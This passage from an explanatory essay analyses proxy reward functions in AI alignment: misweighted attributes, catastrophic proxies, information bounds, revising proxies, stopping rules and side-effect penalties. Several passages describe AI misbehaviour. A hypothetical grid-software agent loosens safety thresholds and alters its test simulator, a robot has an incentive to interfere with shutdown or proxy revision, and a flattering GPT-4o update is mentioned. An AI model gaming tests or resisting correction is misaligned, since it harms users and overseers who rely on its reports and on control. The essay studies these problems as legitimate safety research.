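where the weights wⱼ are positive and add up to 1. Doubling an attribute's share always adds the same amount of utility, and utility falls without limit as any share approaches zero. The best division gives each attribute a share equal to its weight. If the designer assumes the weights vⱼ instead, the robot maximizes Σ vⱼ log fⱼ and spends the share vⱼ on attribute j. Compared with the best division, the designer loses

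Σ wⱼ log(wⱼ / vⱼ),

which is the KL divergence between the true weights and the assumed ones.

Suppose the true weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). A designer who assumes (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) loses about 0.05, and one who makes half that error, with (0.55, 0.3, 0.15), loses only 0.01, so small errors cause little loss. But with (0.699, 0.3, 0.001) the loss is about 0.89, and every further tenfold cut in the last weight adds another 0.46. The loss has no limit when that weight reaches zero, which makes omission the extreme case of misweighting.

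The same formula shows when the proxy improves on the initial state. If the robot starts from a full budget divided into shares sⱼ, the designer gains exactly when the assumed weights are closer to the true weights, in KL divergence, than the initial shares are. An equal split among the three attributes is about 0.07 below the best division, so a designer who starts there gains slightly from the weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Initial shares of (0.45, 0.3, 0.25) are 0.008 below the best, so a designer who starts there loses from the same proxy.

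A rough weight can also be much better than none. In the exponential example, omitting one of the four attributes lowered utility from 0 to −4.1 or −9.1, depending on the lower bound. If the proxy instead gives that attribute a tenth of the weight it gives each of the others, utility ends at −1.3 with either bound, because the attribute falls only to about −2 and never reaches the bound.

This protection comes from diminishing returns, which a linear proxy lacks. Suppose true utility is 2a + b, the proxy is a + 2b, and the budget allows a + b to reach 10. The robot then spends everything on b, just as it would if the proxy had omitted a, and utility is 10 instead of the maximum of 20.

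The recommender example, which starts at a utility of 16, lies between these cases.

| Proxy weights (revenue, engagement quality, diversity, well-being) | Final true utility |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 18.9 |
| 4, 1, 1, 1 | 16.1 |
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | 12.8 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 17.3 |

The designer can give revenue four times its proper weight and still come out slightly ahead. If revenue gets ten times its proper weight, the complete proxy does worse than one that omits well-being and weighs the rest correctly.

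### The worst proxy that increases in every attribute

Wrong weights are only one way to misjudge trade-offs. Cross and colleagues study every proxy that is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute that people care about. They call these "tradeoff proxies" because such proxies can differ from true utility only in how they trade one attribute against another.

Their results cover many methods of optimization at once. An optimizer, in their definition, takes a starting probability distribution over states, a function to maximize (the target) and a number for optimizing power, and returns a new distribution. It must meet four conditions:

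- with zero power, the distribution stays the same;
- more power never lowers the expected value of the target;
- as power grows without limit, the probability of a state close to the target's highest value approaches 1;
- the expected value of the target approaches its highest value.

The last two conditions are equivalent when the target is bounded, as it is in all of the paper's results. They differ when the target is unbounded, because an optimizer could then raise the expected value with tiny chances of enormous rewards while leaving almost all the probability on worthless states.

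A value function is η-catastrophic if, for every optimizer and every starting distribution that gives each state some probability, expected human value ends up at or below η as power grows. Here η is a level of human value below the maximum. For the catastrophic functions described earlier, such as the one in the railway example, η is the minimum human value.

The theorem on tradeoff proxies uses the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. When the set of feasible states is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if some state on the frontier is worth η or less to people. A proxy that increases in every attribute has its maximum on the frontier, so maximizing it cannot leave people worse off than the worst state there. Conversely, for any state on the frontier, Cross and colleagues construct an increasing function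 that has its only maximum at that state.

In the recommender example, the worst state on the frontier puts the whole budget into one attribute and has a utility of 10. So some proxy that increases in all four attributes leaves the designer no better off than a proxy that includes only revenue. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant whose AI system buys ingredients and prepares meals. The system has accurate data on both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Even so, some proxy that rewards both leads it to buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction completely.

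Mentioning every attribute does guarantee that the robot ends on the frontier, which usually excludes the worst feasible state. A tradeoff proxy can be fully catastrophic only if some feasible state cannot be improved in one attribute without worsening another, and cannot be worsened in one without improving another. Cross and colleagues draw a rhombus-shaped region with two such corners, but consider this shape unnatural. It cannot occur in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where the robot can always make every attribute worse by wasting resources. Regions that protect the designer from every tradeoff proxy, such as one where a single state is best in every attribute, are just as unusual.

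The theorem is about the worst proxy in a very large class. A designer who includes everything and knows the weights to within a factor of two does not face the worst case in the recommender example.

### Values that are wrong in only a few states

Cross and colleagues also compare the values that people and the AI system assign to whole states, without breaking the states into attributes. In the finite model behind the railway example, developers release the system if its values differ from human values in at most a share β of all states. If people regard no state as perfect, a single wrong value can make a function catastrophic, so the developers can exclude catastrophic functions only if β is less than 1 divided by the number of states.

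For the railway's two switches, that limit is 1/4. Ten switches have 1,024 states, and thirty have more than a billion. A test of randomly chosen states would probably miss a single wrong value among so many.

Optimizing such a function can look successful for a while. Cross and colleagues give the example of the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies each state's initial probability by e^(kg), where k is optimizing power and g is the value the system assigns to the state, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. To extend the railway example, suppose the crash, which the system wrongly values most, starts with a probability of 1 per cent and each safe setting with 33 per cent.

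| Optimizing power k | Probability of a crash | Expected value to the system | Expected value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At first the optimizer mostly moves probability from the poor safe settings to the best one, which people also want, and the crash dominates only later.

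If people do regard some states as perfect, the developers can tolerate more disagreement. In that case, a catastrophic function must also undervalue every perfect state, since otherwise some optimizer could settle in one of them. With 200 perfect states out of 1,000, and at least three levels of human value, a catastrophic function must be wrong in at least 201 states. However, a system that assigns the top value to both a disaster and a perfect state may still choose the disaster, even though this definition does not count it as catastrophic.

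The continuous model has no such tolerance. A state is a point in an n-dimensional box, and all value functions are continuous and range from 0 to 1. The developers sample states and require the probability that the system's values differ from human values by more than α to be below β. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic function can pass this test for any α and β between 0 and 1.

To construct such a proxy, they start with the human value function and lower its highest values slightly, by less than α. They then add a spike that rises to 1 at the state people consider worst. A second spike, down to 0, keeps the function's range from 0 to 1. If the spikes are thin enough, the test will almost never sample them. But the only maximum is now at the worst state, and enough optimization will find it.

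The test fails because it limits how often the values disagree, not by how much. A limit on the largest disagreement would protect the designer. Suppose a proxy V never differs from true utility U by more than δ in any feasible state. The robot chooses the state that maximizes V, so V is at least as high there as at the designer's best state, where V is at least U − δ. At the chosen state, U is at least V − δ. The designer therefore loses at most 2δ relative to the best state, and gains whenever the initial state's utility is more than 2δ below the best.

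Such a limit is hard to check by sampling. Checking is easier if values cannot change too steeply, because a spike must then have some width. Suppose neither function can change by more than 4 per unit of distance. A system that assigns 1 to the worst state then disagrees with people by more than 0.2 everywhere within a distance of 0.1 from it. But in ten dimensions, a ball of that radius has a volume of less than three ten-billionths, so a test that samples the box evenly would almost never pick a point inside the ball.

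None of these theorems implies that training would produce a catastrophic function. Cross and colleagues call their spiked function "not particularly natural" and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe would require a distribution over the value functions that training might produce. Cross and colleagues suggest one that favours simple functions, because there is evidence that machine learning favours them. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and changing the language can make the probability of any particular function as large or as small as one likes. In the meantime, they recommend limiting optimization, for example with quantilizers, which choose at random among the best-scoring actions.

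### How many bits a safe proxy needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* measures a proxy's accuracy by the mutual information I(r*; r̂), the number of bits that the proxy r̂ provides about the true reward r*. In the paper's model, the designer has a true reward between −1 and 1 for each outcome and gives the robot the proxy. The robot knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. If the robot derives the proxy from a fixed-length message describing what the designer wants, the message must be at least I(r*; r̂) bits long.

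The paper compares the robot's performance with two reference values. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected reward from a policy chosen without knowing the environment or what the designer wants. For example, a humanoid robot with a randomly initialized neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value, V̄, is the best expected true reward from a robot that knows its environment perfectly but maximizes a reward unrelated to the designer's. Such a robot might change the world beyond recognition.

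The paper expects V̄ to be near zero and V₀ to be well above it. It then picks a safety threshold V† between them and calls performance below the threshold catastrophic. A further quantity, p, describes how hard outcomes are to bring about. For any outcome, consider the probability that a capable robot could produce it, averaged over the environments it might be in. The highest such probability for any outcome is p. A proxy that keeps performance at or above V† must then satisfy

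I(r*; r̂) ≥ D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2) / p,

where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the robot maximizes an unrelated one. D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses with these probabilities of heads:

D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

D is divided by p because the designer does not know which outcomes the robot will be able to reach. In a simplified case, outcomes fall at random into 1/p groups, and only one group is attainable. The robot picks the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. Because any group could be the attainable one, the proxy must rank a good outcome highest in nearly every group. Each group takes about D bits, for a total of about D/p.

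One of the paper's examples is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on tests in a simulator. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so the tests still pass. A designer could forbid both tricks but could not list all the others in advance. The paper suggests that describing one acceptable outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient set of alternatives might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

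### Testing the bound's assumptions

The formula gives such enormous numbers only under extreme assumptions. If the threshold is 0.5, the primordial value is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.02, D is only about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the bound is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. For D itself to reach terabytes, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to start with trillions of zeros after the decimal point, so arbitrary outcomes would all have to be worth almost exactly the same.

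The 290 megabytes is a lower bound, so more may be needed. Even that much is a lot to obtain from people's comparisons, since each choice between two answers provides at most one bit, and Gao and colleagues labelled only 100,000 pairs. But human-written text could carry far more information than such comparisons, so it is not clear from these numbers that the requirement is out of reach.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution, so knowing that one outcome is terrible would not help predict the reward of an almost identical one. Real preferences are not like this, as the paper acknowledges. A second theorem groups outcomes that have the same reward and assumes independence only between groups. The same formula holds, but p now refers to the most attainable group instead of the most attainable outcome.

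The paper argues that grouping need not help much, because similar outcomes may all be attainable or unattainable together. This is plausible for narrow groups but not for broad ones, such as all the outcomes in which the grid keeps running roughly as it does today. An exact sequence of events may be almost impossible to reproduce, but a robot could reach some outcome in this group in nearly any environment by leaving the grid alone. If the designer values all these outcomes about equally, p is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to a few bits. A proxy that rewards leaving things alone would be safe, though not very useful. The bound covers only safety, so it does not show how many more bits a useful proxy would need.

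The theorem also requires the true reward to be independent of which distributions of outcomes the robot can bring about. Which policy leads to which outcome may still depend on the true reward, so a random policy can do much better than a random outcome. A later paper by the same researchers, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), casts doubt on the independence assumption. It points out that the present state of the world reveals a good deal about human preferences, because people have changed the world to suit themselves and evolution has adapted them to conditions such as the presence of oxygen. Good outcomes are therefore probably easier to reach from the present state than the theorem assumes.

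These objections weaken the estimate of how many bits safety requires, but they do not solve the basic problem that a more capable robot can reach more of the outcomes the designer never considered.

### What a limited robot can still gain

As noted earlier, a sufficiently limited robot can do some good even with a proxy that carries very little information. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* calls this Goldilocks' Law. Let P₀ be an even mixture of the policies that look best before anyone knows anything about the environment or the true reward. The robot chooses a new mixture P that maximizes

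λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀),

where λ is the optimization pressure. At zero pressure the robot keeps P₀, which is worth V₀ to the designer. As pressure increases, it can move further away.

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that the policies in P₀ may turn out to differ in true value. For any number of bits K above zero, there is then a proxy with at most K bits, and a pressure above zero, at which the designer gets more than V₀. The proof uses the proxy

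r̂ = ηr* + noise,

where η is now a small positive number and the noise is independent of the true reward. A smaller η means fewer bits. When λ starts to rise from zero, the designer's expected reward rises at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the policies in P₀. That rate is positive, so a small enough amount of pressure helps.

The guaranteed gain may be tiny. If η is 0.01 and the policies' true values have a standard deviation of 0.1, expected reward initially rises by only 0.0001 per unit of pressure. The theorem doesn't establish how much pressure is safe or how large the gain can become. The number of bits alone also doesn't determine whether a proxy helps. When the noise is symmetric, as it is in the proof, the proxy −ηr* + noise carries exactly as much information as ηr* + noise, but it does harm from the start. So a designer needs to know that the proxy tends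 to rise with true value across the policies the robot might choose.

### Hackable proxies and catastrophic ones

Almost any error in the weights gives a robot some way to raise the proxy while lowering true utility. Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if it ranks one policy above another when the true reward ranks them the other way round. Marklund and colleagues note that the policy a robot chooses under a hackable proxy can be good, bad or disastrous. In the logarithmic example, the proxy with weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is hackable, but optimizing it still benefits a designer who starts from an equal split.

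Marklund and colleagues therefore define catastrophic performance on a scale between two reference values. The baseline value, V^∅, is the total reward the designer can expect if nobody deploys the robot, with later rewards discounted. The orthogonal value, V^⊥, is the expected total from a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. Formally, it is independent of the true reward and has the probability distribution that the shortest computer program can describe. Performance V is η-catastrophic if

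V ≤ ηV^⊥ + (1 − η)V^∅.

Here η is a proportion between 0 and 1, whereas in Cross and colleagues' definition it is a level of value. At η = 0, any performance at or below the baseline qualifies, including knocking over a vase. At η = 1, the robot has undone everything that made the world better than an arbitrary world.

In their main illustration, people have spent a long time building a city in the computer game *Minecraft*. A world with a random block in every position would almost certainly contain no buildings or parks, and neither would a world made entirely of air. A very short program can describe either of these worlds, but a program that produced a pleasant city would have to include some description of what people like. The argument is informal and depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description, but Marklund and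 colleagues regard such languages as pathological.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine a designer who fears spiders, for whom the worst possible city is one where every building looks like a giant spider. A robot with the wrong goal is very unlikely to build this city. They therefore object to Cross and colleagues' use of the worst possible outcome as the standard for catastrophe. Only a malicious robot would aim for that outcome, and a robot can destroy everything people value without coming close to it.

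We can compare faulty proxies on the new scale. In the recommender example, suppose that utility would stay at 16 without the robot, and let a state with every attribute at zero stand in for the unrelated course of events. The proxy that gives revenue ten times its proper weight leaves utility at 12.8, 20 per cent of the way from 16 to 0. A proxy that mentions only revenue leaves it at 10, or 37.5 per cent of the way. Both proxies are hackable and harmful, but neither destroys most of the utility the designer had.

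The baseline includes progress that people would have made on their own. Marklund and colleagues calculate a baseline value of about 7.8 and an orthogonal value of 0 for a small grid world in which people gradually move towards a desirable square. Of the 7.8, about 4.1 comes from the initial state and 3.7 from later improvement. A robot that stopped all change would therefore lower the value almost halfway from the baseline to the orthogonal value. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which measures gains from the initial state, the same robot would do no harm.

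The definition also replaces the primordial value that the three researchers used before. They now see a problem with defining a catastrophe by what a robot with an unrelated goal would achieve, because this depends on non-obvious facts about the environment. The bound on the number of bits is still mathematically valid, but it does not automatically apply to catastrophes in the new sense.

The new definition averages performance over everything the designer is uncertain about, which can hide rare disasters. In the grid world, a robot that undid everything and scored 0 in one case out of ten, but scored 8.7 in the others, would average slightly more than the baseline of 7.8. It would therefore not count as harmful, let alone catastrophic.

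## Choosing the attributes and revising them as the robot works

A designer who can include only some attributes in the proxy can still choose which ones, and can change that choice as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can turn a guaranteed loss into a gain, provided the robot behaves well enough. They keep the compactness condition of Theorem 2 and also assume that true utility U is concave, the constraint function C is convex, and both are smooth. Roughly, this means that as resources move steadily from one attribute to another, the exchange never becomes more favorable.

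The results share one kind of proxy. The designer takes true utility and fills in the unmentioned attributes at their present values:

Ũ(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K(0)),

where s_J stands for the mentioned attributes and s_K(0) for the current values of the rest. In the recommender example, true utility is a plain sum, so filling in the rest only adds a constant, and the proxy amounts to the sum of the mentioned attributes.

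### Holding the unmentioned attributes fixed

If the robot never changes an attribute that the proxy omits, the proxy equals true utility in every state the robot visits, so raising the proxy raises true utility by the same amount. This result, Proposition 2, follows directly from how the designer built the proxy and holds for any choice of attributes and any amount of optimization.

The gain may be zero, however. The recommender starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), where diversity and well-being take up 98 of the 100 units in the budget. If they have to stay at 7, the remaining 2 units are just enough to keep revenue and engagement quality where they are, so a robot that maximizes their sum cannot raise it. If the proxy is revenue plus diversity instead, the robot can redistribute the 50 units those two use. It moves to (5, 1, 5, 7), and utility rises from 16 to 18. So unless part of the budget is unused,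 a robot that keeps the other attributes fixed can raise utility only if its proxy includes an attribute worth reducing to increase another.

### Mentioning the most sensitive attributes

In Theorem 3, the robot may lower unmentioned attributes, but it must be efficient, meaning that it disturbs the world no more than it needs to for its proxy score. The designer ranks the attributes by sensitivity, the change in true utility per unit of resource, and mentions the J most sensitive in the proxy. Each of these must be strictly more sensitive than every attribute left out. Then, close enough to the current state, every efficiently reachable state with a higher proxy value also has higher true utility.

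The proof compares what the robot buys with what it gives up. Near the current state, every mentioned attribute remains more sensitive than every unmentioned one. An efficient robot spends everything it takes from unmentioned attributes on mentioned ones, so each unit of resource it moves adds more utility than it removes. This advantage grows in proportion to the distance travelled. The error from treating the sensitivities as constant grows with the square of the distance, so close to the start the advantage is larger. (The published proof overlooks the case where one mentioned attribute falls so that another can rise. The conclusion survives, because an efficient robot makes that exchange only if the rising attribute is at least as sensitive.)

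When the recommender starts, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so a designer who can mention two attributes should choose revenue and engagement quality.

A designer who can include only one attribute in the proxy has no guarantee that the robot will raise utility from this starting point, because the two highest sensitivities are tied. If the proxy is revenue alone, an efficient robot may raise revenue by lowering engagement quality. Lowering engagement quality from 1 to 0.9 frees only enough of the budget to raise revenue by 0.09, so utility falls slightly.

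Hadfield-Menell suggests that Theorem 3 may partly explain why optimization tends to work well in the short term. People write objectives that represent their wishes fairly well in present circumstances, but the objectives stop doing so once the world has changed enough.

### Revising the proxy at intervals

Proposition 4 combines many such steps. At each check, the designer finds the attributes that are now most sensitive and gives the robot a new proxy built from them. If the robot moves no faster than ε and the time between checks is δ, it can travel at most εδ before the next check. If every state within that distance lies inside the neighbourhood from Theorem 3 and the proxy has risen, true utility is certain to be higher at the next check.

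Theorem 3 doesn't give the size of the neighbourhood, but a safe distance is easy to find in the recommender example. The proxy works as long as revenue and engagement quality both stay below diversity and well-being, because attributes with lower values have higher sensitivities. The table shows the results for a robot that takes resources evenly from diversity and well-being. The numbers are new calculations based on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example.

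| State (A, B, C, D) | True utility | Sensitivity of A and B | Sensitivity of C and D | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 3.0 |
| (3, 3, 6.40, 6.40) | 18.8 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 1.7 |
| (4, 4, 5.83, 5.83) | 19.7 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| (4.90, 4.90, 5.10, 5.10) | 20.0 | 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.1 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

If the robot can travel one unit of distance a week, the designer can wait almost three weeks before the first check, but near the end has to check more than once a day. If the designer checks weekly throughout, the guarantee holds only until about (3.9, 3.9, 5.9, 5.9), where utility is 19.6, so even fairly infrequent checks secure most of the gain in this example. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the designer must stop the robot, because any further increase in revenue and engagement quality takes away more utility than it adds.

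How much revision can raise utility also depends on which attributes the robot takes from. Suppose it takes only from diversity and leaves well-being at 7. Revenue, engagement quality and diversity then all reach 4.12. These three now tie for the highest sensitivity, so a designer who can mention only two attributes has no safe choice and has to stop at a utility of 19.4. A designer who could mention three would mention these and let the robot take from well-being.

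On another route, the robot raises only revenue and reduces diversity to do so. As it approaches (5, 1, 5, 7), the sensitivity of revenue is no longer clearly higher than that of diversity, while the sensitivity of engagement quality is still 0.5. The designer should then drop revenue and mention only engagement quality.

In general, if the designer can mention k attributes, the guarantee lasts until the k + 1 highest sensitivities are equal. Hadfield-Menell notes that this state may not be the best one. But if the designer can mention all attributes but one, the process has to stop only when all the sensitivities are equal.

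### Pairing the most and least sensitive attributes

Proposition 5 combines revision with the requirement that unmentioned attributes stay fixed. At each check, the designer mentions only the most and least sensitive attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true utility then converges to its highest feasible value.

The recommender example takes only two rounds. At (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and engagement quality tie for most sensitive, and diversity and well-being tie for least. The designer can break the ties arbitrarily, for example by choosing revenue plus diversity as the proxy. As before, the robot then moves to (5, 1, 5, 7), for a utility of 18. Engagement quality is now the most sensitive attribute and well-being the least. With those two as the new proxy, the robot moves to (5, 5, 5, 5), for the maximum utility of 20. Without revision or restraint, a robot that maximized either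 pair would have ended at a utility of 14.14.

The method works because the robot can keep improving the state until it reaches the best one. If two attributes have different sensitivities, the robot can raise U by moving resources from the one with the lower sensitivity to the one with the higher. It can also raise U by using any unused part of the budget. When neither is possible, all the sensitivities are equal and the budget is fully used. Because U is concave and C is convex, no other feasible state is better than this one.

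This argument does not account for lower bounds. If the least sensitive attribute is already at its lower bound, the robot cannot take anything from it, so the process stalls even if moving resources between two other attributes would help. The designer can avoid this by choosing the least sensitive attribute among those still above their lower bounds.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the combined method needs the assumptions behind both of its parts, which seems stricter than necessary. Every rise in this proxy also raises true utility, so the robot need not be slow or efficient, as long as it leaves the other attributes alone.

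### What the designer would have to measure

Neth objects that these methods assume away the designer's original problem. Different states call for different proxies, so the designer must in principle be able to measure every attribute. But people use proxies because some attributes are hard or impossible to measure, and if they could measure all of them, it is unclear why they would need a proxy. Sensitivity is also defined by changes in true utility, so the designer must measure true utility to rank the attributes by sensitivity. And a designer who cannot measure the unmentioned attributes can hardly make sure they stay fixed.

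The recommender example shows this. The designer has to stop the robot at (5, 5, 5, 5), but the proxy measures only revenue and engagement quality. When both reach 5, a designer who knows the budget can infer that the squares of diversity and well-being add up to 50. This is true at (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility is 20, but also at (5, 5, 7, 1), where utility is 18 and the robot should have stopped earlier. To tell these apart, the designer needs at least a rough measurement of diversity or well-being, and well-being is the hardest attribute to measure.

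Neth's point about true utility is somewhat too strong. Choosing the attributes requires only a ranking of sensitivities in the current state, not the value of every state. People can often judge that a site now needs more variety and less advertising, even if they could never write down how much either is worth in general. They also need to know how much of the resources each attribute uses and, for a proxy with several attributes, how to weigh them against each other.

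Neth also objects that Proposition 5 relies on compactness, which rules out utility functions with a lowest value. This matters less here because the designer needs a best feasible state to exist, and the lower bounds on the attributes normally ensure that. Replacing utility with a sigmoid function of itself would multiply all the sensitivities in a given state by the same number, so the designer would choose the same pairs and end in the same state.

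The objection about measurement still limits what a designer can learn from the four results. They show that revising an incomplete proxy can succeed where a fixed one fails, but they don't provide a procedure for a designer with only partial measurements. Hadfield-Menell observes that developers already revise the objectives of deployed systems constantly. They have no guarantee that their revisions follow the right attributes.

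### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes a rule that requires less knowledge. The designer builds the best proxy available and lets the robot maximize it. If true utility starts to fall, the designer stops the robot, looks for a better proxy and starts again. The designer needs to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not by how much or why. Neth compares the rule to an early-stopping strategy that Karwowski and colleagues (2024) suggest for reinforcement learning.

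In the recommender example, if the robot takes resources evenly, this rule stops it just after (5, 5, 5, 5). If the robot takes them only from diversity, the rule stops it just after utility peaks at 19.4, which is also where revision by sensitivity would have stopped. But the rule cannot guarantee a gain, because utility may fall from the start. It also cannot guarantee that any loss will be small if the designer checks only at intervals, because a wasteful robot can do great damage before the first check. And if a robot temporarily lowers utility on the way to a much better state, the rule stops it too soon.

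The main practical difficulty is knowing whether utility is rising or falling, because the effects of optimization may be delayed. Suppose the recommender raises revenue and engagement quality by 1 each per month, while diversity and well-being fall evenly. The designer measures revenue and engagement quality immediately but learns about diversity and well-being only two months later.

| Month | True utility | Utility as the designer sees it |
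|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.8 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 19.5 | 23.7 |
| 6 | 16.0 | 24.0 |

The designer should stop in month 4, but the designer's figures keep improving until month 6, by which time the entire gain has disappeared. These numbers are also new, and a shorter delay would do less harm. Still, following the rule carefully doesn't help if the information arrives too late.

Utility may also fall for reasons unrelated to the robot. Neth mentions natural disasters and hostile parties, whose effects could hide the robot's benefits. Favourable events could also hide the harm it does. A designer can partly separate the robot's effects from those of other events by running the system for only some users and comparing them with the rest. This works poorly for effects that spread between the groups, such as a more hostile public debate.

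Neth considers the rule plausible for public policy, though a government may, for legal or institutional reasons, keep optimizing a measure that has stopped working. OpenAI did something similar to what the rule recommends when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flattering, and again the hard part was recognizing that things had become worse.

### Whether the robot accepts being stopped

All the methods that involve checks assume the designer can stop the robot or change its proxy. This is true by definition in the model, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that a real designer has to ensure that the robot doesn't interfere with revisions.

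A robot that foresees the signal has a reason to interfere with it. At (5, 5, 5, 5), the proxy of revenue plus engagement quality is 10 and could still rise to 14.14. Switching the robot off would prevent that increase, and a new proxy that emphasized diversity would probably lower the old score. So if the robot maximizes its current proxy over the long run and can prevent the revision, it scores higher by doing so. Adding attributes to the proxy doesn't remove this incentive unless the proxy also gives weight to the designer's control.

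Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though he says it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks getting AI systems to accept shutdown is probably easier than constructing the optimal proxy for every state. That comparison favours his rule over revision by sensitivity, because revision needs both the right proxies and a robot that accepts them.

### Penalties for side effects

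Proposition 2 requires the robot to leave unmentioned attributes exactly as they are. A less rigid approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward for disturbing them. In the recommender example, the robot could maximize

A + B − β(|C − 7| + |D − 7|),

where β sets the strength of the penalty and 7 is the starting value of diversity and well-being. The next table shows where the robot ends up for different values of β.

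| β | Final state (A, B, C, D) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | (6.32, 6.32, 3.16, 3.16) | 19.0 |
| 1 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |
| 2 | (3.16, 3.16, 6.32, 6.32) | 19.0 |
| 7 or more | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16 |

The designer gains from any β between 1/7 and 7, so a rough guess is good enough. A penalty also gives the robot a reason to be efficient, because pointless damage now lowers its score, which it doesn't do under the proxy alone. But this penalty is defined in terms of diversity and well-being, so the designer still has to measure them. A useful penalty has to detect disturbances without a list of everything that matters.

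*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) divides the design of a penalty for side effects into two choices. The designer chooses a baseline state of the world and a measure of how far the current state deviates from it. The robot then receives its task reward minus β times the deviation. The penalty should be large enough that a robot crossing a room goes around a vase instead of breaking it to save a few seconds, but a robot making an omelette should still break the eggs because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

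A simple measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. This fails because it has a maximum. Once the robot has done one irreversible thing, further damage costs nothing, so breaking a hundred vases is no worse than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues instead propose relative reachability, which takes every possible state into account. Let R(x; s) be the reachability of state s from state x. It is 1 if the robot is already there, smaller the more steps the robot needs, and 0 if it can never get there. The deviation of the current state x from the baseline x′ is the average loss of reachability over all N possible states:

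d(x; x′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(x′; s) − R(x; s), 0).

Breaking a second vase makes further states unreachable, so it adds to the penalty.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced attainable utility preservation, which measures achievable rewards instead of reachable states. The designer picks a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need not relate to the task. The penalty is the average change, up or down, in how much of each auxiliary reward the robot could earn if it tried. The reasoning is that a robot that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will often stay able to pursue the correct one, which the designer has not yet specified.

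That paper treats writing a reward as a repeated game, in which the designer sees what the robot does and corrects the reward. A correction is useless if the robot has already made the intended outcome impossible. The penalty is meant to keep the robot from doing that, so it complements revision more than it replaces it.

It would not be a substitute for Proposition 2, though. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot can always move from one feasible state to any other, so a loss of diversity is reversible. A version of relative reachability that considers only whether a state can be reached would therefore impose no penalty as the recommender moved to (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0). Versions that count steps do penalize reversible changes, but the penalty depends on how long the changes take to undo, not on how much they matter to the designer.

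### How the penalties performed

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and measure in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. They designed each gridworld to elicit a particular kind of mistake from the robot.

In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person while the robot walks to its goal. When the baseline was the starting state, both the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties led the robot to take the sushi off the belt. Eating the sushi would have changed the world irreversibly, so the robot avoided a penalty by preventing it. The robot with no penalty usually left the sushi alone.

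Comparing the world with what would have happened if the robot had never acted fixes this problem but creates another. In a second gridworld, the robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. With this comparison, several penalties led the robot to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing.

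The stepwise baseline avoided both mistakes. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the robot is penalized only once for each change and gains nothing by undoing it. To catch delayed effects, such as putting a vase on a belt that will break it later, the method also simulates what would happen if the robot took the action or did nothing, and then stayed inactive. With this baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility did nearly as well as possible in both gridworlds. They also passed a test in which the robot has to push a box out of its way without trapping the box in a corner. The simpler reachability measure failed that test under every baseline.

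These results show that a suitable penalty exists in each gridworld, but not that a designer could find it. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300, and for each penalty and gridworld kept the value that scored best on a hidden measure of the designer's true preferences. A designer with access to that measure would not need a proxy. The method also needed an accurate simulator to predict what would happen if the robot did nothing. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is not feasible in environments much larger than a gridworld.

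Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If a robot is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the robot would receive no penalty for spilling it while driving.

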